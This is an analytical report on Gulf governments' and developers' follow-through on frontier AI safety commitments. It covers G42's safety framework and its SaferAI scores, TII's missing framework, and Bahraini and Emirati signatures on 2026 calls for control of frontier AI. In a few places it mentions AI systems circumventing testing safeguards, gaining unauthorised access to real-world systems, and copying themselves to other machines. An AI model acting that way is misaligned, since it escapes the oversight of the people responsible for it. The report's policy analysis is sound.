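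1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come.
3. Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
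4. Decide in advance what to do when a model reaches a threshold and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy it at all if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough.
5. Keep improving these methods, and assign people and money to them.
6. Publish how it is doing all this, and explain what part governments, academics and other outsiders play.

If a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that users can easily bypass the filters meant to block such questions, the fourth step requires the company to fix the filters or keep the model off the market. But the company itself sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the filters, and the commitments contain no penalty for getting any of this wrong.

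Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and this deadline made the promise the easiest to check.

The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer that trails the leaders by a year could reasonably conclude that the first four steps don't apply to anything it makes, though it would still be committed to producing the framework.

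Governments also have a small role. Developers should set their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and give those governments any details too sensitive to publish. For G42 and TII, the home government is the UAE.

### Two Emirati signatories and no Saudi ones

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 original signatories, including G42 and TII. British officials put the participation of Chinese and Emirati companies at the top of the announcement. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, spoke of "rigorous safety frameworks and transparent governance". Najwa Aaraj, who ran TII, repeated her institute's commitment to open-sourcing its large language models.

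More organisations signed later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, runs a tracker called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It covers 20 organisations, none of them Saudi.

The Saudi absence is weak evidence of reluctance. Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, launched a year after the Seoul summit, and no Saudi company or institute was on the participant list there or at Bletchley. But developers could still join after Seoul, as the late additions did, and Humain can publish its own framework without an invitation.

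The table sorts METR's 20 organisations by home country. It counts only frameworks for managing severe risks, so it leaves out IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices.

| Home country | Developers on METR's list | Published a framework on severe risks |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 |
| UAE | 2 | 1 |
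| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 |
| *Total* | 20 | 12 |

One of the UAE's two signatories complied, a lower share than in the United States but a higher one than in France. France's only signatory, Mistral, had published nothing by the deadline, which was the summit France hosted.

It is unclear whether any Gulf developer joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of promises from the 2026 summit. Joining them would not make up for a missing Seoul framework.

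### The risks and thresholds in G42's framework

G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, the same day that Emirati and French officials signed their campus agreement. Two outside groups, METR and SaferAI, helped with the framework. SaferAI is a research organisation that rates companies' risk management, and its own staff also wrote the most detailed account of the framework's contents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which quotes the framework at length and scores it against 65 criteria.

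G42 monitors its models for two dangers, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Each has one threshold:

- **Biology:** a model enables someone with only introductory experience of the subject to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design new weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage".
- **Cybersecurity:** a model automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

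The day after G42 signed at Seoul, the UAE agreed to a ministerial statement that named chemical as well as biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight. G42 has no threshold for chemical weapons or loss of control. It considered "autonomous operations in specialized fields" but, after talking to METR and SaferAI, decided to focus on dangers that could have a large impact and that it could feasibly measure. It may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

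Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 unveils AI safety framework* blurred this distinction by listing "autonomous decision-making risks" among those the framework addresses. G42's own summary describes autonomous operation as a potential future addition.

The omission of loss of control is the biggest gap between what the Emirati government accepted and what its leading developer did, but it is a common one. Safeguards against loss of control scored worst of the kinds SaferAI assessed, with a median of 6%, and even the leading companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

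### How G42 tests its models

G42 tests its models in up to three stages. It first compares a model's results on relevant public benchmarks with those of another organisation's model that is "definitively below the capability threshold". If its own model does worse, G42 presumes that it is below the threshold too.

If the shortcut is inconclusive, G42 runs preliminary tests using public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking. It separately tests whether models trained on DNA, proteins or chemicals can predict complex biological interactions.

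If a dangerous ability is still possible, G42 studies it in depth. Testers try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it (giving it extra training) or letting it use software tools. They compare its answers about biological weapons with those of experts, or check in a safe environment whether it can break into secured systems. "More ambitiously", G42 suggests having volunteers do realistic but harmless laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without. It may also test models it built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages. That could be valuable, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Arabic.

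The shortcut is sensible for a smaller developer, which has little reason to pay for a laboratory trial of a model plainly weaker than one already known to be harmless. But it makes G42 depend on another organisation's tests, and it could fail for specialised models. A model trained on protein data might answer general biology questions badly and still be good at designing a toxin, so the shortcut's reliability depends heavily on which benchmarks G42 considers relevant.

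The bigger weakness is that G42 doesn't say which test scores would cross a threshold. If a model answers 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, an outsider can't tell from the framework whether that score is high enough to cross one. For this reason, SaferAI gave G42 only 25% for defining its warning signs in words and 10% for defining them in numbers.

### Safeguards at each level

G42 has two sets of safeguards, one against misuse by customers and the other against theft of the model. Each has four levels.

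| Level | Aim | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new protection against catastrophic dangers | Published model descriptions, channels for reporting incidents, staff training | None; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Even a determined person can't reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks; theft is highly unlikely | Live filtering of prompts and answers, later review of stored conversations, gradual release | Access by role and location, separate networks, simulated attacks by internal and external testers |
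| 3 | Resist sophisticated misuse, and theft attempts with state support | Live detection of anomalies, adversarial tests with subject specialists, gradual release | Approval by several people for sensitive operations, encrypted weights, access for verified users only |
| 4 | Resist misuse and theft attempts with state support | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

A model that reaches either threshold needs Level 2 safeguards against both theft and misuse, and G42 is supposed to have them ready beforehand. G42 must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't meet the required level against theft, and restrict deployment if it can't meet the level against misuse.

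The second rule is a little weaker than the Seoul commitment, under which a signatory would not develop or deploy such a model in an extreme case. Under its own rule, G42 could keep improving a model that it couldn't yet release safely, as long as the model was protected from theft. "Restricted" could also mean a release to selected customers.

SaferAI gave G42 90% for describing the aims of its security levels, the highest score of any company. That looks generous, since the aim for Level 2 already mentions state-sponsored thieves, and the aims for Levels 3 and 4 both concern "concerted attempts" supported by state programmes. It isn't clear what Level 4 would protect against that Level 3 wouldn't.

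G42 also offers little evidence that it can meet these aims. It doesn't explain why role-based access and separate networks would keep out a state-backed thief. SaferAI gave it 10% for proof that its security measures were good enough and zero for proof that its measures against misuse would work.

### Who decides, and what evidence of use would look like

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees G42's frontier models. Its members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They review risk assessments and investigate breaches, and they receive a report on the most advanced models at least every six months. They can propose changes to the framework, which the company's executive leadership committee must approve.

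G42 was the only company with a dedicated committee of this kind, and SaferAI gave it 90% for that. But all four members are G42 executives, and the framework gives no role to a board risk committee or any other oversight body, so G42 scored zero on both.

External audits should make up for some of this. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance, internal audits, an annual outside review of the framework itself and anonymous channels for staff to report concerns. G42 and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, were the only companies to score above 50% for external audits.

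G42 also promised to give the UAE government "more detailed information" than it publishes. This would be a less useful check than at most companies because the government would partly be checking itself. Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

G42 planned to introduce all this in three phases. Governance and basic security would take the first six months, and wider safeguards and simulated attacks would follow in the next six. Continuous improvement would begin after a year. If the phases ran from publication, the third began in February 2026. By December 2026, there should be at least one annual transparency report, one external audit and three six-monthly internal reports.

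The transparency report would be the most useful evidence, because G42 promised to publish it. It would show that the framework governs real decisions if it named the models G42 had tested and gave their results, rather than only repeating the company's principles.

Revisions to G42's policy could also be informative, because G42 has to add a more advanced threshold whenever a model reaches the current one. Stelling and colleagues noted updates only by xAI and Google DeepMind during their assessment, so G42 apparently made none in that period. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023. Frequent revision isn't necessarily a good sign, though, since Anthropic's third major version removed its promise to pause development regardless of what competitors did.

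### How the framework scores

SaferAI uses a demanding benchmark drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no AI company does well on it.

| | G42 | Median of 12 companies | Best company |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
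| Governance | 38% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
| *Overall* | 24% | 18% | Anthropic, 34% |

G42 scored higher than Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%) and Microsoft (18%). The paper's discussion gives G42's governance score as 42%, but the component scores match 38%.

Most of G42's lead over the median comes from its governance score. On the other three parts, it averages just under 20%, which would put it fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its framework therefore covers who is responsible for safety better than it covers how to tell whether a model is dangerous.

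Stelling and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, which is that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework. A company that takes advice from its future examiner is likely to write what the examiner wants to read. The connection directly raised at least one score, since G42 got 50% for outside validation of its risk models because it had consulted METR and SaferAI. The result is still useful because the paper quotes the passages behind each score, so readers can disagree with the scoring, but those quotations deserve more weight than G42's third place.

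Two other assessments suggest that no company's framework is very strong. The Midas Project, an American watchdog, graded the 16 original signatories on their Seoul promises. None got better than a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. G42 therefore got a B- at best. TII probably got an F, because it is one of exactly six original signatories that have no framework for severe risks on METR's list.

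The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading American developers had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides. G42's framework has the same weakness on thresholds but, at least on paper, does better than most on independent audits and clarity about who decides.

### The Technology Innovation Institute's missing framework

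TII, an Abu Dhabi government research institute, is best known for its Falcon language models. Both METR and Stelling et al. list it among the signatories that have not published a safety framework. TII may have published safety research or model documentation that these lists would not necessarily include, but METR noted partial efforts by IBM and Samsung and noted none by TII.

All the signatories, including TII, promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit. TII could argue that none of its models is advanced enough to count as frontier AI, but this might excuse it only from testing them against thresholds. G42 wrote a framework, though SaferAI doesn't count it among the five leading developers either.

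The missing framework matters more because TII is committed to open models. A company that runs its own chatbot can add filters or withdraw it if it proves dangerous, but a developer can't take back a model's weights once it has released them, as participants at a Bletchley roundtable warned. G42's framework links open release to Level 1, which covers models with minimal hazardous capabilities. A similar rule at TII would require the institute to decide whether each model was safe enough before releasing its weights.

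### The governments' own follow-through

At Seoul, ministers also accepted duties for governments, including setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their countries. These frameworks don't have to be laws, but laws are the easiest to find. Stelling and colleagues identify only two jurisdictions, the EU and California, with rules that refer to developers' safety frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework. Neither Gulf government appears in this comparison, but most of the other governments that signed at Seoul don't either.

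SDAIA's repeated participation in the International AI Safety Report is the clearest case of a Gulf government continuing to work on severe risk after a summit. The UAE could also nominate someone to the report's advisory panel.

A government's nominee to the panel can argue about the science, but that doesn't make the government responsible for the result. The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also drew on reviewers from civil society and industry. A warning in the report about loss of control wouldn't mean that the Saudi or Emirati government agreed with it. However, a participating government would struggle to claim that nobody had told it about the evidence.

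The choice of nominee would indicate how much a government intended to contribute. A specialist in testing models could dispute a chapter line by line, while an official from a protocol department would probably do little more than report back.

Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE helped found the network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of the Seoul leaders' Statement of Intent, which no Gulf state signed. Members compare methods for testing frontier models, so a government would need people who can run such tests to join. If either state set up its own institute, that would be a bigger commitment than signing any of the summit documents. An institute would also let the Emirati government check G42's results instead of just receiving them.

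### What became of the shared thresholds

Governments agreed at Seoul to work on common thresholds, which they hoped to propose by the Paris summit. The law firm Freshfields counted that agreement among Seoul's main outcomes, but neither of the later summit texts includes common thresholds, and developers have been setting their own.

Their definitions of an unacceptable outcome differ widely. In the versions Stelling and colleagues assessed, xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from attacks with weapons of mass destruction or on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. G42 gives no figures.

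The developers' commitments were supposed to prevent some of this, because thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements" that bind a company's home government. Without an agreement on thresholds, G42 has nothing to align its own with. The UAE shares responsibility for the missing agreement with the other 26 countries and the EU. There is no evidence that either Gulf government tried to revive the work or helped to end it.

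### Whether publishing a policy proves anything

G42 arguably sacrificed very little by adopting its framework. The company had to hire some advisers, name a committee and write about a dozen pages. It won't have to give up any revenue until one of its models gets close to a threshold, and its shortcut for weaker models may delay that for years. Stelling and colleagues also raise the possibility that companies behind the frontier find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

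The pause rule fits this explanation well. G42's framework still included an apparently firm promise to pause development, while Anthropic, which is much more likely to have to honour such a promise, dropped its own. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee compliance either. xAI promised to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that should have contained them.

G42's promises still have some value because the company committed to annual external audits and public reports. Outsiders can ask for these and draw conclusions if G42 doesn't produce them. TII has given outsiders nothing comparable to check.

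Many other signatories did less than the UAE, as its defenders usually point out. Of the 27 countries that agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, only four were home to a developer with a published framework: Canada, South Korea, the UAE and the United States. But this comparison slightly overstates the UAE's record, because most of the other 23, including Saudi Arabia, had no developer among the signatories and so had no framework to publish. Several of the 23 did more in other ways. Britain, for example, set up an institute to test other countries' models.

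G42's framework may also owe little to the Emirati government. If the government had wanted its developers to take severe risk seriously, its own research institute, TII, should have been the easiest to persuade, but TII published no framework. G42, which The National reported had Microsoft's backing when it signed at Seoul, had more reason than TII to reassure American partners and the officials who control chip exports. A wish to look trustworthy in Washington would explain the difference better than a national policy on frontier risk would, though that motive wouldn't make G42's safeguards less useful if the company applies them.

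## Gulf responses to the 2026 calls for control of frontier AI

Bahrain and the UAE signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. Bahrain, which is on none of the four summit lists, also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar are on neither call's published list.

At the summits, signing was the easy option, and a signature could be little more than a courtesy. Few governments signed the 2026 calls. More than 170 UN members did not sign the September text, and almost none were asked why, so the governments that did sign probably did so deliberately. Both texts also explicitly call for keeping AI under human control, so no minister could have signed thinking they covered only problems such as biased hiring software.

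A signature on the 2026 calls is therefore stronger evidence than one at the summits was, but the lack of a signature is weaker evidence because almost no one signed.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is about 240 words long, states that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". Ministers at Seoul had described models that might evade human oversight, and the leaders who signed the Call treated this as something that had started to happen.

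They made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

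The third request revives the shared thresholds that governments discussed at Seoul and then dropped. For example, if a company found that its new model could break into power grids unaided, the institution might call governments together before the company released it.

The text is weak in places. The signatories want mandatory testing, but they ask companies for it, and no government promises a law. The word "explore" doesn't commit anyone to an institution. The signatories also don't name biological weapons or use the word "catastrophic". But they insist that AI must stay under "human direction, oversight and control", which is enough to count as frontier-risk language.

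Twenty countries and the European Commission were listed as signatories at the launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister had both signed. Foreign minister Abdullatif Al Zayani signed for Bahrain, and Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the foreign minister and a deputy prime minister, signed for the UAE. They are the only Arab signatories. Every other country except Türkiye signed through its president, prime minister or chancellor.

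Two of the six Gulf states signed, compared with 18 of the other 187 UN members (about 10%). The list remained open to other leaders, so more Gulf governments may have signed since.

### What the Emirati signature is worth

The available reports contain no warnings about catastrophe from Emirati officials at the summits after 2023, so Sheikh Abdullah's signature is a change. It came from the foreign ministry, whereas the earlier warnings came from Al Olama, the AI minister. An international institution that can verify what AI developers are doing would be close to the nuclear-style monitoring that Al Olama proposed in May 2023.

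The UAE signed a proposal to look into a new international body. The United States, whose chips the UAE depends on, did not sign, and at New Delhi it had rejected any international mandate to govern AI. The UAE's signature therefore doesn't look like an attempt to please Washington.

A less flattering explanation is that the Call appealed to Emirati officials because it addressed access to AI. It twice refers to countries' unequal access to AI and the expertise needed to test it, and Al Olama had told the UN in July that access must have priority. But even an official who cared only about access would have had to accept the Call's sentence about AI systems breaking into real-world networks.

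An appeal also differs from a negotiated declaration in that its signatories publicly ask others to act. The UAE therefore has a somewhat better claim to have argued for the language than it had at Bletchley or Seoul, but no evidence shows that it shaped the text.

### Bahrain's seat on the Security Council

The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed the planned briefers as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, vice-chair of an independent scientific panel on AI.

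Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI and told the UN Security Council that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The briefings came amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and "slip beyond human control" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

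Bahrain holds a Council seat for 2026 and 2027, the Bahraini news site GDN Online reported while the country held the Council's rotating presidency. Al Zayani had told the General Assembly about Bahrain's election a year earlier, according to a United Nations summary of his speech. When he signed the Call as foreign minister, Bahrain was about to take part in a Council meeting on the same subject.

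No account has turned up of Bahrain or any other Gulf state speaking at that meeting. This is poor evidence that Bahrain was silent, because Council members usually speak at such meetings and reporters may have focused on the three famous executives. The UN publishes verbatim records of the Council's public meetings, and the record for 23 September should show what Bahrain said, if anything. If its delegate supported licensing, that would be stronger evidence of Bahrain's position than either of its signatures.

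Governments without a seat on the Council can also take part in its open debates. Qatar did so in September 2025, when Sultan bin Saad Al Muraikhi, its minister of state for foreign affairs, led its delegation to a debate on AI and international security, according to the foreign ministry's *Qatar Participates in High-Level Open Debate on AI and International Peace* (2025). Qatar signed neither of the 2026 calls, but probably not for lack of interest in AI as a security problem.

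### The three commitments in the Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) placed the meeting on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference. The resulting declaration refers to the Security Council meeting, the September Call and the companies' promises from Seoul.

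It contains three commitments, as set out in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

1. **Common evaluation.** Policymakers, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format and set up a shared public repository, which could include testing methods and results.
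2. **Responsibility.** The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. Developers will disclose known risks and build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Policymakers recognise that the law has to make clear who answers for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
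3. **Early warning.** Signatories will share information about serious incidents, and they call rapid alert systems essential. Policymakers will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The first commitment contains the language on severe risk. In one sentence, the signatories say they want to focus on misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains", meaning cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". This covers both of the dangers that ministers had named at Seoul and adds two kinds of weapon.

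France's own summit in 2025 had played down such dangers, but twenty-one months later the French president was collecting signatures for a text about loss of control. Gulf delegates had mostly followed the host's agenda at the summits, and any who did so again would have discussed the subject too.

The declaration's enforcement is much weaker than its description of the danger. Developers promise to support independent evaluation, but the same sentence qualifies the promise twice, with "where appropriate" and "as appropriate". The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

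Signing also required little of Bahrain, because the heaviest duties fall on the companies that build frontier models, and no Bahraini company is on the list. No other Gulf company is either, although G42 and TII had both signed the commitments at Seoul. But some duties apply to the Bahraini government. An engineer at a data centre near Manama who discovered that a model was copying itself to other machines should now have a confidential way to tell the authorities. Whether Bahrain sets up such a channel would be a fair test of how seriously it takes what it signed.

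### Why some reports name six countries and others nine

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's page, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

Most of the confusion arose because the declaration, according to a note on the Canadian page, "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated". The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in the meeting, so they may have needed only a few more hours to clear their signatures. BetaKit and Stanciuc still reported six countries on 10 November, after the Dutch page had gone up. BetaKit linked to the Canadian page, so it, at least, probably used the shorter list.

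The Dutch list adds three names to the Canadian one but leaves out the company Sakana AI and the four civil-society signatories. The two governments' texts also differ slightly. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version doesn't. The wording was apparently still changing on the day of the meeting.

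Both lists include Bahrain and no other Gulf state. No official list later than the Dutch one has been found, so Saudi Arabia or the UAE could have joined after 10 November.

### Bahrain's own account

Bahrain's crown prince and prime minister, Salman bin Hamad Al Khalifa, joined the Paris meeting by video at Macron's invitation. The Bahraini newspaper Akhbar Al Khaleej reported his remarks the next day. They are the closest thing so far to a Bahraini explanation of the signature, though they don't explain it directly.

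The crown prince said that no state could govern AI alone and called for a single international framework to regulate and develop it. He wanted common standards for testing AI systems and verifying that they are safe, and clear rules on who is responsible for their use. He said incidents involving AI should serve as a warning that requires an international response. He also promised that Bahrain would keep helping to draft international rules.

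The declaration's three commitments cover testing standards, accountability and incidents, in the same order as the crown prince's remarks. He was about to sign the declaration and had presumably seen the text. Al-Ghamdi's remarks at Bletchley had similarly matched the British hosts' published objectives, so the resemblance doesn't show that the crown prince was speaking from conviction. The crown prince warned that AI could become a tool for threatening security and stability, but his reported remarks don't mention biological weapons or systems that escape control.

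His request for verification may not be why the word appears in the French and Dutch texts. The September Call already included it, and any of the five governments on the Paris list that had signed the Call could have asked for it.

Bahrain had other reasons to accept Macron's invitation. Akhbar Al Khaleej had reported talks in Manama between Macron and Bahrain's king about three weeks earlier. Within days of the AI meeting, the crown prince met Macron in Paris to discuss maritime security and the two countries' strategic partnership (Alkhalouf, 2026, *Le Bahreïn et la France examinent la sécurité maritime et la coopération*). Bahrain is a small state in a dangerous region, so it has good reason to help France, a permanent member of the UN Security Council.

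Courtesy to France can't be the whole explanation. Bahrain had signed the September Call seven weeks earlier, when France had not. One of its ministers had also attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, as Akhbar Al Khaleej reported. Macron also visited Qatar in October, according to a joint statement on the Élysée's website, but Qatar is not on the Paris list.

Bahrain's membership of the Security Council fits the timing better. AI was on the Council's agenda in 2026, so Bahraini diplomats needed a position on it, and they could take one from two texts that were already written. This would also explain why Bahrain signed two much more demanding texts within nine months, even though it had stayed out of the New Delhi declaration, which any interested government could apparently have joined. This is a guess, because no Bahraini official has given it as a reason.

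### Absence as evidence of resistance

Only five countries are on the lists for both calls, and Bahrain is the only one outside Europe and North America.

| | On the Paris Call lists of 9–10 November | Not on those lists |
|---|---|---|
| **On the September Call's launch list** | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | UAE; also Australia, Germany, Singapore, Spain and ten others |
| **Not on that list** | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia; also China, India, South Korea, Switzerland, the United States and most other countries |

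Absence from the September list was not reliable evidence that a government opposed strong language about controlling AI. Stanciuc drew attention to six absent AI powers: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Within two months, three of the six had signed a declaration that mentions loss of control, and one of those three had organised it.

Norway is a similar case over a longer period. It is on neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul list, but it helped launch the September Call.

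Absence from the Paris lists is weak evidence that a government does not favour this kind of language. This rough calculation assumes that governments that signed the September Call do favour it. Of the 20 countries that signed the Call, 15 (75%) are missing from the Paris lists, compared with 169 (98%) of the other 173 UN members. Absence from Paris was therefore only about 1.3 times as common among governments that had not signed in September as among those that had. Signing in Paris was about 11 times as common among the September signatories as among the other governments. Some of that difference must be due to whom Macron invited, but the asymmetry is large.

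Bahrain's crown prince was invited to the meeting. No report has turned up of a Saudi or Emirati leader receiving or declining an invitation, and neither has a full list of the 50 or so participants. Participants didn't have to sign, since the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting and the United States did not sign.

Saudi Arabia's absence from both calls could reflect resistance, but many other countries were also absent. Of the 27 countries that had agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 15 are on neither list, including South Korea, which co-hosted that summit, and Switzerland, which will host the next one. Bad relations with France are an unlikely reason, because Macron had received the Saudi crown prince at the Élysée in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Welcomes Saudi Crown Prince at the Elysee, Les Invalides* (2026). The absence is consistent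 with Saudi Arabia following Washington, as was its position on the 2025 Paris statement, but also with it following Beijing or paying little attention to the subject.

Still, Saudi Arabia did not sign the 2025 Paris statement or either call, three texts in a row that some of its neighbours signed and the United States did not. Slow paperwork is a slightly less likely explanation for three absences than for one. The absences would begin to look like a policy if a Saudi official publicly criticised mandatory testing or an international institution, but no such criticism has turned up.

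The UAE's absence from the Paris Call is easier to misread because it signed a separate declaration in Paris that week. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) covers that declaration, which dozens of countries signed, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily take it for the Paris Call. Emirati officials were evidently willing to sign a French text on AI safety. They may not have been invited to the leaders' meeting, or they may have hesitated over duties that would apply to G42 and TII. A sudden turn against controls on frontier AI is one of the less likely explanations, because Abu Dhabi, which is due to host the 2028 summit, had signed the September Call only seven weeks before.
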